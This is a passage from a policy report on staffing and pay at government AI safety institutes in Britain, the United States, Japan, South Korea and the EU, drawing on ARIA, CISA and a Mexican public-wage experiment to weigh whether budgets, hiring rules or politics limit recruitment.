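Special pay can seem unfair to public servants who do equally demanding work. Gareth Davies, who audits ARIA's accounts as head of the National Audit Office, earned £235,000–£240,000 in 2025–26, according to the office's *2025-26 senior staff salary* (2026). ARIA's chief executive earns about £145,000 more for running an agency of 86 staff, which few people would say is a harder job than auditing the British government.

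ARIA justifies its pay by the need to recruit, keep and motivate able people. Its remuneration committee also considers what ARIA can afford and the state of the wider economy. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, said that hundreds of highly qualified people applied for the chief executive's job. This suggests that the salary was high enough, but it may have been higher than necessary. Fisher received the same salary as her predecessor.

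ARIA pays all its programme directors the same, to be fair and to make them feel like equal peers. But AI companies pay far more than most employers of ecologists, so a single rate that attracts a good ecologist may be too low for an AI researcher, and one that attracts the AI researcher may be more than the ecologist would require. UK AISI's allowance avoids this problem by varying with the level of the post, but it creates more pay differences between colleagues.

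### Accountability

Critics also worry that bodies with special freedoms escape scrutiny. Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, and Democracy for Sale, a newsletter that investigates money and influence in politics, complains that much of ARIA's spending remains unknown. Clark (2025) argued for the government in *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* that ARIA is too small to handle many information requests and should concentrate on funding research. In the House of Lords, the government added that ARIA publishes who receives its funding and that the National Audit Office audits it every year (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 8th July 2025*, 2025).

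These safeguards are reasonable but incomplete. ARIA publishes its executives' pay by name but not what it pays programme directors, each of whom can design programmes with budgets of around £50 million. The public cannot get this information through a freedom of information request. ARIA pays every new director the same rate, so it could publish that rate with little administrative work.

Conflicts of interest are a separate concern. In September 2026 the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to Clifford's plan to remain ARIA's chair while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked what would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing himself from decisions. ARIA already requires board members to declare their interests and publishes the declarations, but this does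 not remove the conflict.

Neither problem comes from high pay itself. Clifford receives only £25,000–£30,000 a year from ARIA, and a government could give a body freedom over salaries while keeping it under the Freedom of Information Act. The objection applies more strongly to ARIA's full set of exemptions than to its pay.

### Cost

Higher salaries need not cost much if they go to few people. ARIA spent £10.4 million on staff in 2025–26, about 7% of its total spending. Paying 20 specialists £50,000 more each would add £1 million before pension and tax costs.

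Costs are harder to control when many people qualify. CISA ran a retention scheme, separate from the new hiring system, that paid more than $138 million between 2020 and 2024. The Record's *DHS inspector general* reported that CISA's human resources office had not kept records of who received the money. At least 240 ineligible support staff received $21,000 to $25,000 a year, according to FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA*, or at least $5 million in total for each year they were all in the scheme. The inspector general warned that this waste could make it harder to keep people with scarce skills.

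The administration decided to end the retention payment scheme, which covered nearly half of CISA's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that the payments had always been temporary and that it would rely on the Cybersecurity Talent Management System instead. That system would let CISA check who has the skills before paying extra for them. But existing employees had to apply like everyone else when the system opened, so a specialist who loses the retention payment may find it easier to apply to a company.

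## Placement or budget: comparing the cases

A lack of money probably explains most of the staffing gap at the American, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Rules on pay and recruitment were a bigger obstacle for the European AI Office in 2025, and for UK AISI before it obtained its exceptions in 2024. Politics has disrupted staffing mainly in the United States. These judgements are tentative, because none of the five institutes seems to publish how many of its funded technical posts are vacant.

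### The five institutes side by side

Budgets are hard to compare because governments announce them in different ways. Britain gave UK AISI £240 million in its 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That is £80 million a year if it covers three years or £60 million if four, so the roughly £63 million implied by ABC News's comparison with the American centre is plausible. The European AI Office started in 2024 with €46.5 million in reallocated EU funds, according to the personal essay site veda.ng.

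| | Britain | United States | Japan | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host body | Cabinet Office (DSIT until July 2026) | NIST | IT promotion agency | ETRI | European Commission |
| Legal status of specialists | Civil servants, often for two years | Federal employees, for up to four years | Agency employees, for up to five years | Laboratory employees | EU contract agents, for up to six years |
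| Normal pay ceiling | £145,000 | $197,200 | ¥20.55 million | No figure | About €112,000 |
| Fastest way to hire | Exception with class approval | Direct-hire authority | Contract under the agency's own rules | Loan from ETRI | Contract from a pool of applicants |
| Secondees | Yes, number missing | From universities and non-profits, number missing | From ministries and companies, number missing | Eight from ETRI at the start, current number missing | Mainly from national governments, number missing |
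| Budget | About £63 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | ¥8.8 billion, one-off | 8.9 billion won in 2026 | €46.5 million to set up, annual figure missing |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | About 34 | No figure (31 staff in all) | 6 model testers | No figure (38 in the safety unit) |
| Known gap | Number of vacancies missing | No team hiring | 29 below its target for March 2027 | Too few posts for testers | About 15 below its planned total in July 2026 |

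The number of technical staff seems to rise with the budget. South Korea has six testers on about $6 million a year, the United States has about 34 staff on $15 million including the loan, and Britain has more than 100 on about $80 million. However, the staff figures measure different things. The American figure comes from a South Korean lawmaker's office, and the figure for the European safety unit includes non-technical staff.

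### Why comparing countries is not enough

This pattern does not prove that budgets explain the differences in staffing, because a government that worries more about AI will probably give its institute a bigger budget and also fight harder for flexible pay and faster hiring. Britain did all three, so UK AISI would look well staffed whichever one made the difference. The gap in priorities between Britain and the United States is large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on its centre to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

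Hiring can also affect the budget, since an institute that hires good people finds it easier to justify a larger one. Local job markets also differ, and CAISI recruits in San Francisco, near the companies that pay the most.

Existing comparisons of the institutes have the same problem. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests that a focus on technical work may have helped the British and American institutes attract top researchers, citing Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. This is plausible because both men joined institutes that paid far less than AI companies, but two famous recruits show little about whether an institute can fill dozens of ordinary posts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published the study, lists the main criticisms of the early institutes as a narrow focus, overlap with existing bodies and closeness to industry. It does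 not include staffing, perhaps because the institutes were still very new.

Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* deals more directly with placement. It describes UK AISI as a new body with flexible, start-up-like staffing, and the American and Japanese institutes as new bodies that developed more slowly. It describes institutes that grew out of existing organisations as more comprehensive but more bureaucratic and resource-intensive. That description fits the European AI Office quite well, but it fits South Korea's institute less well, because borrowing eight people from ETRI let it open quickly. The line between new and existing bodies is also blurry, as UK AISI was new but had to follow civil service recruitment rules from the start.

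Institutes also compete with each other for staff. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) sets out options for UK AISI and the European AI Office, from jointly funded training and staff exchanges to continued competition. Exchanges would spread knowledge, but only training would add to the number of experts. At least two people had already moved from the European office to the British one in 2025, so competition has probably favoured Britain.

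### What each explanation predicts

We would expect an institute's staffing and spending to differ depending on whether rules, money or politics limits it most. If rules on pay and recruitment are the main limit, it should have vacancies and unspent money. If money is the main limit, it should spend its budget and never create the posts it needs. If politics matters most, staffing should change with the government or its priorities, even when the rules and budget stay the same.

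A general shortage of experts and restrictive rules are hard to tell apart, because both leave posts empty. Checking whether suitable people work for other employers nearby can help. In London and San Francisco many do, so a better offer could presumably attract some of them. But people who understand both biological weapons and language models may be so rare that no employer can hire many.

In Britain, unspent money is hard to trace to UK AISI. The institute's former ministry, DSIT, spent £735.5 million less than it had planned in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025). That is more than ten times the institute's annual budget, so nearly all of it must have come from elsewhere. DSIT's budget memorandum for 2025–26 (2026) includes AI in the same spending line as broadband and two regulators. The ministry reduced that line by about £15 million during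 the year, but the memorandum does not show whether any of the money had been meant for the institute.

The European AI Office in 2025 is the best example of posts that stayed open. It had senior vacancies, and it lost candidates during its slow selection process. Modest pay and the citizenship rule probably made the shortage worse. By mid-2026 the office also wanted more posts, so it was short of both people and funded posts.

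CAISI fits the budget explanation better. NIST last updated its notice of the centre's hiring pause on 30 September 2026, the last day of the federal fiscal year. The centre's two-year loan ended with that year, so it may have stopped hiring because it was about to lose $5 million a year. NIST has not confirmed this, and the president had asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in 2027, so managers had some reason to expect more money.

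A lack of funded posts seems to have limited the Japanese and South Korean institutes more than pay rules did. Their hosts had freer pay rules than CAISI, whose pay ceiling is set in federal law, but little money to give them. If pay rules were the main limit, both institutes should have found it easier than CAISI to build technical teams. But before 2026 the Japanese institute could not test models itself, and the South Korean institute has only six people who do so.

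### What the budgets can buy

The following calculation shows how many people CAISI and UK AISI could employ if they spent their whole budgets on staff and paid everyone the normal maximum salary. For CAISI, that maximum is the 2025 figure.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million | £63 million |
| Salary | $195,200 | £145,000 |
| Benefits or pension | $68,320 (35% of salary) | £21,613 |
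| Employer National Insurance | None | £21,000 |
| Cost per person | $263,520 | £187,613 |
| Staff the budget could pay for | About 38 | About 336 |
| Staff if salaries doubled | About 19 | About 178 |

Employer National Insurance, a British payroll tax, is 15% of pay above £5,000. The last row assumes that UK AISI would double salaries by raising the technical talent allowance, which does not count towards the pension.

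An institute also needs offices, administrators and computers. The Institute for Progress multiplies NIST salaries by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, a ratio it takes from NIST's budget documents. This raises the cost of a researcher on $195,200 to about $350,000. Adding its allowances for overheads, contractors and computing brings the total to roughly $455,000 per person. At that rate, $10 million would support 22 people and $15 million would support 33. The centre had about 34 relevant staff, so it was probably already about as large as its funding allowed.

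Doubling pay would strain CAISI's budget far more than UK AISI's. If UK AISI has 100 specialists, all on the top salary, doubling their pay would cost another £16.7 million a year, about a quarter of its budget. The institute could afford this, but only by giving up some computing or research grants. Doubling the pay of 34 people at CAISI would cost another $9 million, almost as much as the centre's entire funding from Congress.

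A higher pay ceiling would therefore be of little use to CAISI without a larger budget. In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed amendments addressing both pay and funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). One would have raised the funding that the House bill authorises from $20 million to $100 million a year. Another would have removed the cap on the number of "critical technical experts", whom the centre could pay as much as the vice president. He withdrew both and acknowledged that the right numbers were not yet clear. Fifteen such experts on $290,000 each would cost about $5.9 million with benefits, more than half of the centre's current appropriation, so removing the cap would make little difference without more money.

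Estimates of what the centre needs vary widely. The Institute for Progress estimates that a basic version would cost $26 million a year and one that could carry out all its tasks would cost $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre, according to ABC News. None of the three is neutral, since both think tanks want a bigger centre and the centre might test OpenAI's models.

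The Institute for Progress assumes an average salary of $195,200, so its $84 million would pay for roughly 180 people without changing the general pay ceiling. It wants higher pay for senior researchers and team leaders, but believes NIST can already offer this through federal schemes for senior scientists. The America First Policy Institute puts more weight on pay. It describes federal salaries as a fraction of what companies offer "even to median AI talent", but also complains that the centre lacks proper funding and a basis in law.

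### Before and after in the same country

Changes within one country are stronger evidence than differences between countries, because the local job market and the public's attitude to government usually change more slowly than a budget or a hiring rule.

UK AISI grew from about 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 in 2025–26 (DSIT 2026). The institute advertised posts at Levels 5 and 6 for £105,000 to £135,000 in both 2024 and 2026, so higher pay did not cause the growth.

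The exceptions from open recruitment are a better candidate. In an interview for GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, named several obstacles, including rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance. He added that even well-meant practices, such as hiding candidates' names or using standard interview panels, can make it harder to spot people with unusual technical skills. Class approvals let the institute get around some of these obstacles.

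The team grew no faster with the exceptions than before, and it also needed money for the new posts. The exceptions probably mattered most for particular people who would have dropped out of a longer process.

When the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, little else changed at the same time. Its advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September, has the same salary at every level as the security engineer advertisement that closed in July. The new ministry made no difference to the pay the institute offered, at least in the first two months. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, estimates that reorganising ministries can still cost hundreds of millions of pounds, partly because the government has to align civil servants' salaries. Moving an institute to another ministry seems a poor way to solve a pay problem,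 because the same national pay rules still apply.

Placing an institute outside the civil service might make more difference. South Korea relaxed the rules for ETRI in January and June 2024, but ETRI's AI Safety Institute opened only that November, so nobody can compare its hiring before and after the change. The science ministry has had trouble filling its own AI posts, which suggests that ETRI was the better host. But the institute's testing team was still tiny about two years after ETRI gained freedom over pay, so that freedom was not enough.

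The American institute is the best test of the political explanation. When the administration changed in January 2025, the institute kept its host agency, pay bands, direct-hire authority and $10 million appropriation. But within weeks its director had resigned and nearly all its staff were at risk of dismissal. Hiring later resumed and then stopped again, though the appropriation had not changed.

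The test is imperfect because the end of the loan could explain the later pause, and the April 2025 order on trial periods also changed the rules. But the order was a political decision, and neither the order nor the end of the loan explains the near-dismissals in February 2025.

In Britain, by contrast, the institute kept growing after the governing party changed in July 2024, so a change of government need not disrupt an institute if the new ministers want to keep it. Foreign governments can also threaten an institute's work. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The companies restored access after 17 days. Losing access permanently would have removed one of the main reasons researchers accept the institute's pay.

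Japan will provide another test, but its institute received far more money and a higher pay scale at nearly the same time. If the institute reaches 60 staff by March 2027, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. If it falls well short, a lack of suitable people or slow hiring will become a more likely explanation, because the institute will have had both the money and the freedom to offer higher pay.

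### An experiment with public pay in Mexico

None of these cases shows what would happen if an institute offered higher pay and changed nothing else, but economists have run that experiment with other public servants. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican programme that sought to hire 350 community development agents in 2011 for poor and often violent areas.

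The government advertised the jobs at colleges in 106 places. It offered a wage of 5,000 pesos a month, about $500, in 65 randomly chosen places and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. Because the wage was assigned at random, any systematic difference between the two groups of applicants should be due to pay. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured their intelligence, personality and interest in public service. The programme then chose at random which eligible applicants to offer particular jobs.

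*The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that the higher wage attracted better candidates. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test than applicants offered the lower wage, and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher on motivation for public service, by 0.09 standard deviations, contrary to the common worry that raising public pay attracts people who care only about money.

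The higher wage also raised the share of people who accepted the job by 15.1 percentage points, from 42.9% to 58%. The effect was largest for unattractive jobs. At the lower wage, every extra ten kilometres from home reduced acceptance by 2.7 points, while at the higher wage distance had almost no effect.

Dal Bó and colleagues put the elasticity of labour supply at about 2, so 10% more pay would bring in roughly 20% more workers. If the same held for AI specialists, UK AISI would need to raise pay by about 22% to employ 50% more of them, since 1.22 squared is about 1.5. Going from 100 specialists on £145,000 to 150 on about £178,000 would raise the pay bill from £14.5 million to £26.6 million. Each additional specialist would cost about £243,000, because the existing 100 would get the rise too. UK AISI could afford this, but it shows why a finance ministry might resist a rise that looks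 modest for one person.

The real elasticity for AI specialists could easily be lower. The Mexican applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last jobs, so the two wages were 12% below and 17% above that average. UK AISI's ceiling is much further below what leading AI companies advertise, and even a ceiling of £200,000 would be 16% below the bottom of their range. An increase that raises an offer above a candidate's current salary may have a much larger effect than one that only makes the pay cut smaller.

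The Mexican programme also had more than six applicants for every job, and it could train people with general ability. An AI institute needs people who have already spent years learning to work with language models. In the short run, higher government pay would mostly draw such people from companies and universities rather than increase their number. That could still be worthwhile if they would otherwise be making models more capable.

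The experiment's findings on motivation and unattractive jobs probably carry over better. Some of the most serious drawbacks of working at these institutes, such as the one-year trial at CAISI or the two-year limit at UK AISI, have little to do with salary. Higher pay might persuade more candidates to accept those terms, and nothing in the Mexican results suggests it would drive away people who care about the mission.

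J-PAL notes that the study did not test whether the better-qualified applicants did better work once hired. Researchers have since studied financial incentives for tax collectors in Pakistan, but a tax collector's results are much easier to measure than an AI tester's. The American cyber-security hiring system involved skills closer to those needed for AI testing, and its slow start suggests that higher pay achieves little if managers do not know how to offer it.
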